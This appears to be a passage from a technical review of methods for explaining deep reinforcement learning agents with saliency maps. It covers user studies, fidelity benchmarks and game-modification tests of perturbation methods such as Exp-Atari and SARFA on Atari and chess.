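In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues measured the saliency maps instead of inspecting them by eye. They added up the saliency within each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged the result over 50 fixed frames. They repeated this throughout training for ten agents per algorithm and game, using four algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN predict the returns of actions, while A2C and PPO learn a policy directly.

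In Breakout, all four algorithms at first shifted attention from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. The bricks' share of attention later rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. So the maps had pointed to a real weakness that did not show in the agents' scores in the normal game.

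They traced part of the difference to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. Shrinking the buffer reduced attention to bricks and made DQN agents less sensitive to the colour change. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

These maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, but Beylier and colleagues repeated the main results with Exp-Atari's blur and an adapted score:

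$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(I)-F(I')\rVert^2$$

Here *F* is the list of 512 activations in the network's last hidden layer. This avoids comparing the logits of one algorithm with the Q-values of another, but it changes what the map explains. In Breakout, an A2C network turns the 512 activations into five outputs (four logits and a state value). The activations can therefore change in at least 507 independent directions without affecting any output, and the score counts those changes in full. Using this layer also merges Exp-Atari's blue and red maps, because the policy and the state value both depend on it.

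The adapted score confirmed that DQN and QR-DQN rely heavily on the bricks, although the shares differed between methods. It was also less precise. In a custom version of Pong, more than 60% of the saliency fell on the background, as one might expect, since blurring leaves a wide halo around each object. The on-screen score display received more saliency than with relevance propagation. Beylier and colleagues suggest that saliency from the agent's paddle spilled onto the display when the paddle was near the top of the screen.

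In another test, the researchers varied which of the custom game's two balls earned rewards. When 20 agents per version could reach only one ball at a time, they mostly went for the one their maps highlighted more. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this. The adapted Exp-Atari score showed the same preferences, though less distinctly.

Perturbation maps can also be compared with where people look. Beylier and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Guo and colleagues in which the maps of PPO agents came to resemble human gaze as training went on, and the resemblance rose with performance. This doesn't validate the maps, since an agent may play well while using different information from a person.

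### SARFA and the chess players

The main evidence that SARFA's maps help people comes from chess. Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with a map from one of three methods, and the player had to find the best move.

| | No map | SARFA | Exp-Atari | Object saliency |
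|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time (seconds) | 77.53 | 67.02 | 70.95 | 102.26 |

SARFA's maps raised players' accuracy by 16 percentage points and saved them about ten seconds. Players did worse with the other two kinds of map than with no map. Puri and colleagues observed that Exp-Atari's maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

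The paper's text doesn't match this table. It describes object saliency as "marginally better" than no map, but players with those maps solved less than half as many puzzles and took 25 seconds longer. The introduction says SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut time by 31% compared with existing approaches. In the table, SARFA's accuracy is 32 points higher than Exp-Atari's and its time is 6% shorter. Compared with object saliency, its accuracy is 48 points higher and its time is 34% shorter. The paper also gives two sources for the puzzles, Chess.com in the main text and Lichess in the appendix.

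The table is probably more reliable because it is more specific, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures. Puri and colleagues also give no margins of error. If every player attempted every puzzle and the four versions were equally common, each percentage is based on about 150 answers.

A larger problem is that the study tests the maps as hints. Stockfish had already found the move, and the map highlighted the pieces that made it work. A good hint shows only the key pieces, but an accurate account of the engine's calculation might include many more and be less helpful for solving the puzzle. The study shows that SARFA produces good chess hints, which is useful for teaching but doesn't establish that players understood Stockfish any better.

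### Agreement with experts

SARFA's area under the curve of 0.92 on the 100 puzzles has a similar limitation, because it measures agreement with experts rather than fidelity to the engine. Three players rated above 2200 marked the important pieces, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA's scores matched these labels better than the scores from Exp-Atari or object saliency did.

A grandmaster could draw a map that matched the labels almost perfectly without running the engine. If an engine chose the right move for a strange reason, a faithful map would differ from the experts' labels and score lower. Puzzles make it especially hard to separate the engine's reasons from the experts', because each puzzle has a single correct move that both the expert and a strong engine will find.

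These figures also all come from Stockfish, which was not trained by reinforcement learning. For agents that were, including the Atari players, Puri and colleagues give only example maps. They report no user test and no check against a known answer like the hint pixels.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), which proposes a different explanation method, includes a user study that measured plausibility instead. Participants saw maps from three video games and answered yes or no to whether the explanation was reasonable and matched their own understanding. A map that confirmed a mistaken belief about the agent would score well.

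A better design gives the agent a goal that people can't guess from the rules. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) does this for SARFA and other methods. It uses Ms. Pac-Man agents trained on four goals, some intuitive and some not, and asks people to work out an agent's goal from an explanation of its decision. As with the hint pixels, the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the map.

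This is a demanding test for SARFA. A bright dot on the map shows that the dot affected the agent's choice of action, but not whether the agent was seeking the dot for points or avoiding it.

### Predicting what an agent will do

If a map explains an agent, it should help people predict the agent's next move. Iyer and colleagues tested this for object saliency with 40 participants, who watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before an important move. One group then saw three screenshots and the other saw three saliency maps. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant.

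The averages don't show the large differences between clips. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected the agent to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would go down. In another clip, the screenshot group did better.

Maps may therefore help most when an agent doesn't behave as a person would, which is plausible but tentative. Three of the ten clips showed a difference at the usual 5% level, but none of these differences would pass a standard correction for making ten comparisons. The map group also had no screenshots at the decision point, so the study tested maps as a replacement for the game screen, whereas most users would have both.

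In a separate task, participants judged whether a set of maps came from the clip they had just watched. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second, so training may help people read these maps.

### Maps compared with other explanations

For a larger study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which an agent chose one of four targets to attack, and recruited 124 people with no training in AI. One group saw only the game. The other groups also saw saliency maps, "reward bars" or both. Reward bars split each Q-value into the types of reward the agent expects, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one.

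The maps came from perturbations that made sense in the game, such as removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy or changing an object's health by 30%. This approach is closer to object saliency than to Exp-Atari's blur.

After 14 decisions, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (*p* = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, reward bars had a significant effect (*p* = 0.012), but maps did not (*p* = 0.086).

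Maps and reward bars helped people notice different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. The agent's value estimates also wrongly included penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars. A map can show that a friendly fort affects a Q-value, but not that the Q-value includes a penalty the agent will never receive.

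More explanation did not reliably improve predictions. In three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate and those who saw none were the most accurate. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. When the agent's choice seemed counterintuitive, no group did better than random guessing.

### Which moments to show

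In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) studied whether saliency maps add anything to a well-chosen set of video clips. They recruited 133 people online and showed them three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. Some participants saw clips of typical play, and others saw "highlights", moments when the agent's Q-values differed greatly between actions. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, produced by layer-wise relevance propagation rather than a perturbation method.

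Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Showing them highlights instead of typical clips clearly raised the average score, from 1.5 to 2.5 without maps and from 0.73 to 2.55 with them. Adding maps did not significantly help, and may even have distracted people, since the score for typical clips was lower with maps than without.

There were some hints that the maps helped. People with maps were more likely to recognise that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Maps also seemed to help viewers of typical clips identify the better player (*p* = 0.062) and viewers of highlights write better descriptions (*p* = 0.088). The last two results are not significant, and the researchers made several such comparisons.

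In a shorter account of the study, Huber and colleagues suggest why the maps had so little effect. Most participants did not mention them when justifying their answers. Maps in a moving video are hard to follow, and it isn't obvious what they imply about skill. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area. The hint-pixel survey avoided this difficulty because relying on a row of dots outside the game is obviously suspicious.

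One of the three agents received a 100-point penalty when a ghost ate it, and Huber and colleagues report that this made it fear ghosts more strongly. The result supports Greydanus and colleagues' suspicion that the missing penalty mattered in the earlier debugging case, although they mapped a different kind of agent.

Researchers in this line of work then paired highlights with other explanations. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the maps with reward bars because the maps had proved "lacking". Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded from three user studies that explanations built into the agent, such as reward bars, worked better than those computed afterwards. The drawback of reward bars is that the agent must be trained to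 predict each type of reward separately.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) instead showed people altered frames in which the agent would have chosen a different action. These images helped participants understand the agents' strategies, but participants were not satisfied with the images. Asking users whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out what they learned from it.

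## Checking that a map reflects the network

Chess players and survey participants can show whether a map is helpful or plausible. We have to alter the network or its input and check the map against the result to test whether it matches what the network computes. Huber and colleagues ran two such tests on five perturbation methods. They describe their work as the first computational evaluation of fidelity for maps of deep reinforcement learning agents.

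The benchmark used four DQN agents, each trained on a different Atari game, and 1,000 states from each game. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man badly. The benchmark tested Exp-Atari, SARFA and three methods from image classification. Occlusion covers a small square and records the drop in the chosen action's Q-value. RISE covers random parts of the screen many times and scores each pixel by the average Q-value when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the frame into segments of similar colour, blanks out random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the segments that remain.

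### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the first test. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. For the function *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient map is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the map. Some well-known methods for image classifiers failed because their maps hardly depended on the weights.

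Huber and colleagues gave the output layer random weights and redrew the maps. They then randomised the layer below as well, and continued until the whole network was random. At each stage they compared the new map with the original using three measures of similarity, based on pixel ranking, local structure and edges. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on all three, so a high score indicates that the maps are similar.

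Most of the methods passed, but Exp-Atari's maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomized the output layer. This is a serious failure, since the output layer turns the network's internal features into Q-values. They tried two fixes. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

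Their explanation is that the original formula measures a general disturbance in the outputs. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, makes this more concrete. Let Δ*h* be the change that a patch causes in the last hidden layer, and let *W* be the weights of the output layer. The Exp-Atari score is then ½‖*W*Δ*h*‖². If we replace *W* with independent random weights that have a mean of zero and a variance of σ², the expected score for *n* actions is

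$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

So each patch's score depends roughly on how much the patch disturbs the hidden layer. The more actions there are, the closer the score stays to the average for that amount of disturbance. If the weights are normally distributed, it typically deviates by about 71% with Breakout's four actions and 33% with Frostbite's 18. The old and new maps will therefore look alike if the patches that disturb the hidden layer most also moved the trained Q-values most. A single action's Q-value is different, because random weights make it as likely to rise as to fall.

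*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a variant of Exp-Atari that scores the shift in hidden activations, so randomising the output layer couldn't change the resulting maps.

If Exp-Atari scores only the chosen action, it becomes object saliency with blurred patches. Even with this fix, the score mixes the state value with the advantage, so the method can pass this test and still highlight regions that did not influence the choice.

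The test is better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a noisy method can score well just because its noise differs each time. It also shows that randomizing the top layers preserves some statistics of the network's activations, so there may be a good reason for a clean map to stay similar. LIME's maps, for instance, kept similar edges because LIME uses the same segments every time. The Exp-Atari result is harder to dismiss because Huber and colleagues compared two formulas on the same agents with the same blur.

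### Restoring the frame piece by piece

The second test, the insertion metric, checks whether the highest-scored pixels have the most effect. It starts from a frame with none of its original pixels. Huber and colleagues restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map scored highest. They recorded the network's output after each step and computed the area under the resulting curve, which amounts to the average output across the steps.

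Suppose the network outputs 0 for the blank frame and 1 for the full frame, and its output depends only on whether the ball is visible. The area is then close to 1 if a map ranks the ball first and close to 0 if it ranks the ball last. Random maps average about 0.5.

A deletion test instead removes the highest-scored pixels from an intact frame. Huber and colleagues left it out because they felt it was too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. Its first step, removing the top patch, roughly repeats the measurement that gave that patch its score, whereas an insertion test adds the patch to an almost empty screen.

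They measured both the chosen action's Q-value and its advantage over the mean, because a patch can shift the Q-value without affecting the choice. They divided each Q-value by the one for the original frame, since Pac-Man's Q-values ranged from around 1 to 50. They also tried rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1, but the results became far more erratic. They think this is because the agents sometimes gave the blank frame a higher value than the real one, which turns the rescaled curve upside down.

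The test also needs something to put in place of the missing pixels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) had found that this choice affects the results of such tests on image classifiers, so Huber and colleagues ran every test twice, once with black pixels and once with random brightness values between 0 and 1. The 2019 paper also found that the tests rank methods inconsistently from image to image. Its measure of consistency, Krippendorff's α, never rose above 0.48, and values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable.

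The table shows results for the advantage, the output that matters for explaining a choice. The "random map" baseline restores pixels in random order.

| Game and fill | Random map | Exp-Atari | Occlusion, black squares | SARFA, black circles | SARFA, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, black | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.23 |
| Frostbite, black | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Space Invaders, black | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
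| Breakout, black | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Pac-Man, random | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.52 | −0.74 | 1.12 |
| Frostbite, random | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Space Invaders, random | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Breakout, random | −0.76 | −1.52 | −0.42 | −0.92 | −0.40 |

With black fill, SARFA using black circles scores far higher than Exp-Atari, but most of that lead comes from the circles. When SARFA uses a blur, as Exp-Atari does, its Pac-Man score drops from 1.70 to 0.23, close to Exp-Atari's 0.15. Its lead also mostly disappears in Frostbite and shrinks by nearly half in Space Invaders.

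Occlusion is a fairer comparison for the SARFA formula because both methods paint patches black. SARFA beats occlusion by 0.31 to 0.63 in all four games, so its formula seems to help find what affects the choice of action.

In every game, with random fill, SARFA does worse than a random map when it uses black circles and better when it uses a blur. Huber and colleagues found this surprising because blurring is meant to avoid depending on a particular colour.

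Occlusion was usually the best method for the Q-value. With black fill, it scored 3.08 in Pac-Man and 5.65 in Frostbite, compared with 0.83 and 1.53 for SARFA. Its scores also depended on the colour of the occluding squares. With random fill, black squares scored below the random map in both games (0.54 and 0.56), while grey squares scored 2.98 and 3.54. Grey may have worked well because it is the average of the random values.

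The maps show the same division between the two outputs. None of the SARFA maps for Pac-Man that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the score display, although maps from the other methods often did. The display is a good indicator of how the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

### Why the fill matters so much

Even for a linear model, the best method depends on how the test alters pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that occlusion and RISE are among the optimal methods for such a model if the test sets pixels to zero, but plain gradients are optimal if it adds random noise instead.

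Which pixel matters more can depend on how the pixels are perturbed. For example, a model's output might be the weighted sum of two pixels' brightness, where the first pixel has a weight of 3 and a brightness of 0.1, and the second has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9. Painting them black lowers the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 raises the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Both rankings are correct, because painting a pixel black measures how much it currently contributes to the output, while adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to changes in it.

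In Atari, restoring a black background pixel to a black frame changes nothing, so black fill treats the empty background as if it contained no information. With random fill, an object may be hard to recognise until the test also restores some of the clean background around it. A blur map has a wide halo around each object, so the test restores those surroundings early. This could explain why blur does well with random fill, but nobody seems to have tested the idea on these agents.

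Picard and colleagues found another problem in tests on a standard image classifier. Insertion ranked the methods fairly consistently across 11 kinds of fill, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the classifier's normal inputs. The Atari version of the test has the same weakness, since its early steps show the agent a few scattered pixels on a black or noisy screen.

### What the scores reward

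An area can exceed 1 only if some partly restored frames get a higher Q-value than the real frame. Occlusion's area of 5.65 in Frostbite means that the partly restored frames got, on average, more than five times the real frame's Q-value. States with a Q-value close to zero may have inflated this average, because dividing by a tiny number gives a huge ratio.

The order in which good and bad objects return also affects the curve. Removing the ghost in the earlier example raises the Q-value from 5 to 8. Occlusion gives the ghost a negative score, so it returns last and the curve can stay near 1.6 until the end. Exp-Atari squares the shift and gives the ghost a high score, so it returns early and lowers the curve back to 1.

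The insertion metric therefore penalises Exp-Atari for highlighting an object that does affect the network. This may help explain why Exp-Atari never beat the random map by more than 0.19 in Pac-Man or Frostbite, on either output or with either fill. Its maps might do better on a test of how quickly the output settles near its original value, from above or below.

The scores behind these averages also vary widely between states. With random fill in Space Invaders, SARFA with a blur scored 1.02 ± 3.7 (mean ± standard deviation), and the random map scored 0.89 ± 4.2. Even with 1,000 independent states, that difference would be smaller than its standard error, and states from the same game are not independent. The difference is much clearer with black fill in Pac-Man, where SARFA scored 1.70 ± 0.8 and the random map scored 0.06 ± 0.3.

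Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns. LIME did best on most measures there, including the advantage with black fill, where it scored 0.71 and SARFA scored 0.53. Breakout also had the largest spreads. With only one agent per game, we can't tell whether the exception is due to the game or to that particular network.

Anyone reusing the code should check how it computes SARFA's *K*. The preprint by Huber and colleagues gives *K* as the divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, but the journal version gives the correct form, 1/(1 + *D*<sub>KL</sub>). Both versions report the same results, so one of the formulas doesn't match the code.

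### Tuning on the test

Huber and colleagues chose the patch sizes and colours by trying 4,918 settings and scoring each with the insertion metric. Testing every setting on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so they used ten varied states. They chose these from 22 candidate sets on Pac-Man, keeping the one whose ranking of 28 versions of occlusion best matched the full set's. The rank correlation was 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the Q-value.

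They also ruled out any setting that took more than three seconds per map, which affected the results a good deal. SARFA's best setting, black circles with a radius of 1, had a combined tuning score of 7.03 but took 12 seconds, so they used a setting with a radius of 2, which scored 1.46. RISE took about 5 seconds with 3,000 masks, and LIME took up to 34 seconds with the slowest way of dividing the frame.

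Exp-Atari had only ten settings, one for each radius from 1 to 10. A radius of 3 scored best among those that met the time limit, at 0.94. The original default of 5 scored −0.84, although Huber and colleagues used slightly larger frames and a different kind of agent.

Tuning a method on the same test used to evaluate it is circular. Tuning could select a setting because it suits the test's black frames, and this would then be counted as fidelity in the final comparison. Huber and colleagues did not tune for the randomisation test, so that result does not have this problem.

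In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) took this kind of tuning to its limit on image classifiers by optimising each image's map directly to maximise its insertion score. On VGG16, a standard network, the score rose to 0.73, compared with 0.43 for RISE. But the maps were fragmented, and the same optimisation could produce the desired classification from a completely black image in at least 92.8% of cases.

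Zhang and McMillan then switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction. The optimised maps kept 79% of their insertion score, while maps from ordinary methods kept 36% to 42%. So the optimised maps largely produced the right output through other channels in the network.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) defend direct optimisation in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They trained a network to produce maps with high insertion scores, and the maps also did well on other measures and passed the randomisation test. The two findings may be compatible, because a single network that produces maps for many images is probably less able to exploit the quirks of each one.

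Choosing among ten or twenty settings gives even less freedom, so the circularity in the Atari benchmark is probably mild. It matters most for the choice of colour, where the method clearly matches the test. Tuning on some episodes and testing on others, with a fill not used in the tuning, would mostly remove the circularity.

### Recovering the action from the map

If a map shows what drives an agent's choice, it should be possible to recover that choice from the map. Chen and colleagues based their pellet vote, which they call action reconstruction, on this idea. In the simplified Pac-Man, when only pellets within a set distance counted, the vote matched the agent's move in 66% of frames with occlusion maps and 52% with SARFA maps. With maps from three gradient methods, the match rate was only 28% to 30%, close to the 25% expected from picking one of four directions at random.

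The simplified game suits occlusion unusually well. Its input is all zeros and ones, so changing a pellet's 1 to 0 produces an ordinary state with one fewer pellet. A gradient describes what would happen if the 1 became 0.99, a value that has no meaning in the game.

With image inputs, the advantage over gradients mostly disappeared. In Space Invaders, the plain gradient reached 38%, compared with 34% for occlusion and 35% for SARFA. In Breakout, occlusion reached 46%, the plain gradient 44% and SARFA 34%.

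These figures are also circular, because Chen and colleagues report the agreement at whichever distance limit made it highest. With their distance-weighted vote, which has no such limit to tune, SARFA's agreement was close to occlusion's in the simplified game, while the gradient methods stayed below 30%.

High agreement doesn't prove that a map is faithful. A rule that ignored the maps and always sent Pac-Man towards the nearest pellet might also predict many moves, and it would make a useful baseline. Chen and colleagues also found that some maps gave high scores to distant food, although perturbing all the features at a large distance rarely changed the agent's action. The vote discounts distant features, so agreement can be high despite this kind of error.

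### Tests that let the agent keep acting

The tests described so far examine only one decision. Cheng and colleagues describe a common alternative for reinforcement learning in which researchers remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. Removing the same number of unimportant features should lower performance only slightly.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) apply this idea to a robot controller that receives camera images, readings of its own position and a written instruction. They replaced one or more of these inputs during selected phases of a task, let the robot continue, and recorded whether it succeeded. Across 30 simulated tasks, scores based on final success identified the critical inputs more faithfully than scores based on the immediate change in action.

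This result weakens the case for methods like Exp-Atari and SARFA, which measure only the immediate change. But Kim and Park also used final success to judge the scores, so the comparison favours their own method. Their approach would also take a lot of computation to apply to individual pixels. They estimated each task's scores from 128 random orderings of the inputs, and each ordering required a series of complete runs.

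Researchers could eventually test explanation methods on a machine whose workings are fully known. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass through it. Their version exactly reproduces the screen and memory of all 64 supported games. Researchers could use it to check whether a method identifies which byte of memory controls a given pixel. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown only a qualitative example with gradients. A method that explains the console correctly could also still fail on an agent's network.

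### Choosing a method and a perturbation

Huber and colleagues advise choosing the method to fit the question. In Pac-Man, they recommend SARFA with black patches for finding which objects' presence affected the choice of action, and occlusion with black patches for finding which affected the agent's estimate of its situation. Together with the other results, this suggests the following procedure:

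1. Decide which output to explain. For the choice of action, use SARFA or the drop in the advantage. For the agent's estimate of its situation, use the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, or Exp-Atari's value map if the agent has a critic.
2. Decide what it means for a feature to be missing. To ask whether an object's presence matters, paint it in the background colour. To ask whether its exact position matters, blur it.
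3. Try several patch sizes on a few episodes, using an insertion test that measures the output from step 1 and starts from a similar fill. Include a random map for comparison.
4. Test the best setting on new episodes, with the same fill and with a different one. If it beats the random map with only one of them, say so wherever the map appears.
5. Give the output layer random weights and redraw the map. If it hardly changes, don't use it to explain why the agent chose one action over another.

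## Testing an explanation by changing the game

A saliency map can pass every fidelity check without showing which strategy the agent uses. If a map correctly shows that the ball affects the choice of action, the agent might be tracking the ball, or it might only be using the ball to time a memorised sequence of moves. People tend to fill this gap with a plausible explanation. They can test it by changing the game and checking whether the agent behaves as the explanation predicts.

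### Two strategies read from maps

The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with the "kill shot". When they watched it play without maps, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the maps were bright almost only at the agent's own paddle before the shot and at the ball after it. They concluded that the agent was exploiting a deterministic game with a precise series of actions, and that it had overfitted to this particular opponent.

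This goes well beyond what the map shows. The opponent would be dark on the map whether the agent had memorised a routine or was keeping track of the opponent in its LSTM. Two changes to the game would help distinguish these cases. Repeating the agent's previous action at random moments would disrupt a memorised routine, and changing the opponent's behaviour would test for overfitting. Greydanus and colleagues report neither test.

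In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so the ball gets behind it and scores many points by bouncing between the bricks and the ceiling. Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game. Instead, the far left of the wall lit up suddenly and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They took this to mean the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

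But the evidence came from the critic's red map. A critic could learn that a nearly finished tunnel predicts points even if the actor only returns the ball.

### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers make this kind of leap. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, from 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

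| Type of map | Claims | Explain behaviour | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Jacobian) | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation (Exp-Atari) | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object saliency | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention (built into the agent) | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Eight of the claims, including the ones about the kill shot and the tunnel, are from Greydanus and colleagues, and none had a follow-up experiment. Maier and colleagues point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified maps only for the hint pixels, a feature they had inserted themselves.

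The experiments that did exist were simple. In one, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent went past the pellet without eating it.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

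The survey is small and covers papers only up to 2019, but the practice seems to have continued. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes studies for typically mapping a single agent in a few states and interpreting the result by eye.

### From a claim to a test

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

*Concept X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned representation R, which results in behaviour B.*

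For the tunnel, the explanation is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The map is evidence only that the bricks are salient. Nobody can directly observe whether the agent has learned to identify tunnels, but we can use this claim to predict the map and the agent's behaviour in situations it hasn't yet faced.

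To create those situations, Atrey and colleagues alter the state of the game and let the game draw the new frame. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that gives the experimenter control over every object. They distinguish three kinds of change:

- A *distortion* alters the pixels but not the state of the game. Exp-Atari's blur is an example.
- A *semantics-preserving* change alters the state but keeps the concept in the claim intact, such as moving the whole brick wall sideways, tunnel included.
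- A *fat-hand* change accidentally alters the concept as well. Teleporting the player to a new position might do this, since it also changes which enemies are nearby.

The best tests change the game while preserving its semantics. If the agent has a general representation of tunnels, it should respond in much the same way when the tunnel is in a new place.

### Bricks, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims, two about Amidar and one about Breakout, on A2C agents with no memory layer. They made gradient, Exp-Atari and object saliency maps for each claim. They did not test SARFA.

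Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks in Breakout sideways, and in a further test also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. The researchers also mirrored the bricks, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle, but the resulting Exp-Atari maps did not mirror the original map. They conclude that the tunnel's saliency depends on its location, so the agent has not learned to aim at tunnels in general. They give only example maps for this case, with no numbers.

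The second case concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the score display was often as salient as the player. The claim was that the agent used the score to guide where it went next. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the reward and the display's saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs. They correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency.

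| Displayed score | Object saliency | Exp-Atari | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5–20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5–20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one value | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The changes affected the reward to different degrees, usually because the agent died early. The display's saliency followed much the same pattern as before. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour.

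The paper's text describes the object saliency correlations as insignificant for all but one change, but its results table has *p*-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those *p*-values are hard to interpret because they were calculated as if 1,000 consecutive steps were independent. After an agent died, Atrey and colleagues also set the saliency to zero and froze the reward, which could create some correlation by itself.

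The weak correlations also count less against the maps than they seem to. Changing the display harmed the agent's play, as one would expect if the agent used the score as a guide. An agent that always reads the display would depend on it just as much when the number is wrong, so an accurate map should stay bright there. The experiment does show that a map can look normal while the agent is failing.

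The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Using object saliency, Atrey and colleagues found little relation between distance and saliency in normal play. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant.

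Exp-Atari's results are less clear. In normal play, all five enemies were more salient when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, although Atrey and colleagues describe this as a lack of correlation. Moving the enemies mostly removed the pattern, which suggests that something other than distance had caused it. Only the enemy with the most data still had a correlation, of −0.126 (*p* = 0.01). A person who noticed that nearby enemies were brighter on the Exp-Atari maps would therefore probably have been wrong to attribute this to distance.

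### When the map changes along with the game

Atrey and colleagues' interpretation of the Breakout result assumes that an agent's policy should treat a shifted or mirrored tunnel like the original, which a network isn't guaranteed to do. Its convolutional filters detect the same pattern anywhere, but the layers after them have separate weights for each position. An agent that has only ever dug on the left may not have learned how to use a tunnel on the right. If so, a saliency map that goes dark when the tunnel moves could accurately reflect a strategy that doesn't generalise.

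Later evidence makes this reply more plausible. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, introduced HackAtari, software that modifies Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's shields three pixels to the right, a change that people often don't notice. A DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 475, and even a one-pixel shift reduced it to 1,314. A PPO agent was much less sensitive, scoring 1,406 in the original game, 1,533 after the one-pixel shift and 1,158 after the three-pixel shift. So networks can respond very differently to states that look equivalent to a person, but how differently depends on the agent.

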